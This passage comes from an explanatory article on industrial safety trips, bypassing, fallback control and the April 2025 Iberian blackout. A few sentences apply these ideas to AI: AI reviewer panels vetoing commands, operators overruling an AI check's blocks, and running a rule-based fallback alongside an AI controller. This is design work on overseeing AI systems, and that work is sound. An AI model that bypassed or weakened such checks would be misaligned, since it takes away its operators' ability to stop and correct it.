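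The right arrangement also depends on whether acting needlessly is worse than failing to act. The redesigned MCAS acts only if its two sensors agree, because the aircraft can fly without it. The tank's trip should close the inlet if either of two gauges reads high, because an overflow is worse than a pause. Similarly, letting any member of a panel of AI reviewers veto a command would stop more harmful actions than a majority vote, but also more harmless ones.

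### When staff bypass the protection

People eventually disable a safeguard that often stops work needlessly. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, told investigators after its 2010 explosion that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew.

Even brief bypassing can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive trip. On the figures in the table, one-out-of-two voting is three times as reliable as two-out-of-three. If its false trips lead staff to bypass it for two and a half hours a year, that advantage disappears. A full day's bypass each year would make it more than 20 times as likely to fail when needed as it would be without any bypassing. A calculation that leaves out how staff react to false trips can therefore favour the arrangement that is less safe in use.

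Staff still need bypasses for maintenance, but the plant can make each one expire automatically, display it on the operator's screen and require a second person to approve it. The plant should also treat each spurious trip as a fault to investigate. The developers of Auto GCAS did this work before release by measuring what pilots would tolerate. Engineers could similarly ask operators which of an AI check's blocks they would have overruled, then correct the limits before anyone has a reason to disable them.

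### When there is no safe way to stop

Closing an inlet makes a tank safe, but some systems have no safe state they can enter immediately. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6 percent of its full-power heat just after it shuts down, so its cooling has to continue. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane may avoid a crash but block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco.

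For these systems, stopping the AI means handing over to something that can keep operating. Engineers have to design the whole sequence, such as slowing down, leaving the road and parking, and make sure enough power, sensors and working controls remain to complete it. The handover also has to happen early enough for the fallback to recover.

A sudden handover to people can fail too. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew had lost control. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, noted in 2012 that the pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

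The problem also occurs in smaller aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's warning that relying too much on autopilots and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain.

Fallback software can also become outdated. A controller tuned five years ago may no longer suit a plant with a new pump and a worn valve, and nobody will notice while the AI controls the plant. Running the fallback regularly would expose the problem and show whether the AI is still better. In the trials at Trane's two sites, the AI and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days, so the fallback was never idle for long. Alternating permanently would give up too much of the AI's benefit, but a plant could run the fallback for a few hours each month, when conditions are calm and an experienced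 operator is on shift.

### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after protection systems disconnected many generators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the blackout affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

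Generators help control a grid's voltage by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. When a generator absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped because its voltage was too high, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts 19 seconds later, and 928 more within about two seconds after that. Each loss raised the voltage further and set off more trips. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

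Each trip could protect the equipment behind it, but together the trips brought down the grid. The same could happen to five tanks that share an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, with each normally receiving 0.2. If one tank's trip closes its inlet, the other four receive 0.25 each, and after a second trip the remaining three receive 0.33. Each trip protects one tank but makes the others fill faster, unless something also reduces the shared supply.

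Some of the generators should not have disconnected when they did. Power Magazine reports that the panel found thresholds set below the required limits, and that some equipment tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage spike to pass. An earlier Spanish government report also found "apparently improper" disconnections, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. But even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Rosenthal's distillation column had the same fault, with a limit set where the process would normally operate.

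These settings were only part of the cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including earlier grid oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Many renewable generators did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants provided less help controlling it than the rules required.

As the last line of defence, automatic systems disconnected customers to balance supply and demand. They also worked as designed but failed because, like a plant's trips, they covered only the hazards their designers had in mind. Engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, so they could not stop a rapid rise in voltage.

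Elsewhere, the grid needed more automatic action. Spain's operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but had to connect them by hand. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically. It also wants grid operators to verify generators' protection settings and to investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation, before the same fault contributes to a larger failure.

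Some of the disconnections helped. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, protective devices kept the loss of synchronism, in which parts of a grid stop running in step, from spreading deeper into Europe. Making a plant's trips slower or less sensitive is therefore not enough to solve the problem. Engineers also have to study how each trip affects the equipment around it and which trips are likely to happen together.

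There had been warnings before the Iberian blackout. New Power's *Wild fire caused European 'grid split' event in July* reports that about 3.8 gigawatts of small and medium-sized generation in Spain and Portugal disconnected automatically when part of the European grid briefly split in July 2021. North Macedonia had a blackout on 18 May 2025, three weeks after the Iberian one. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country had been running its grid above the 420-kilovolt limit that day, and that the high voltage tripped every transformer between its main grid and the lower-voltage network.

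Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. Power Magazine reports that several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and that some units meant to start without outside electricity had trouble doing so. Voice communications also failed at some generators and local network companies. The panel recommends realistic tests of the self-starting units every three years, and joint training at least as often for the people who would use them.
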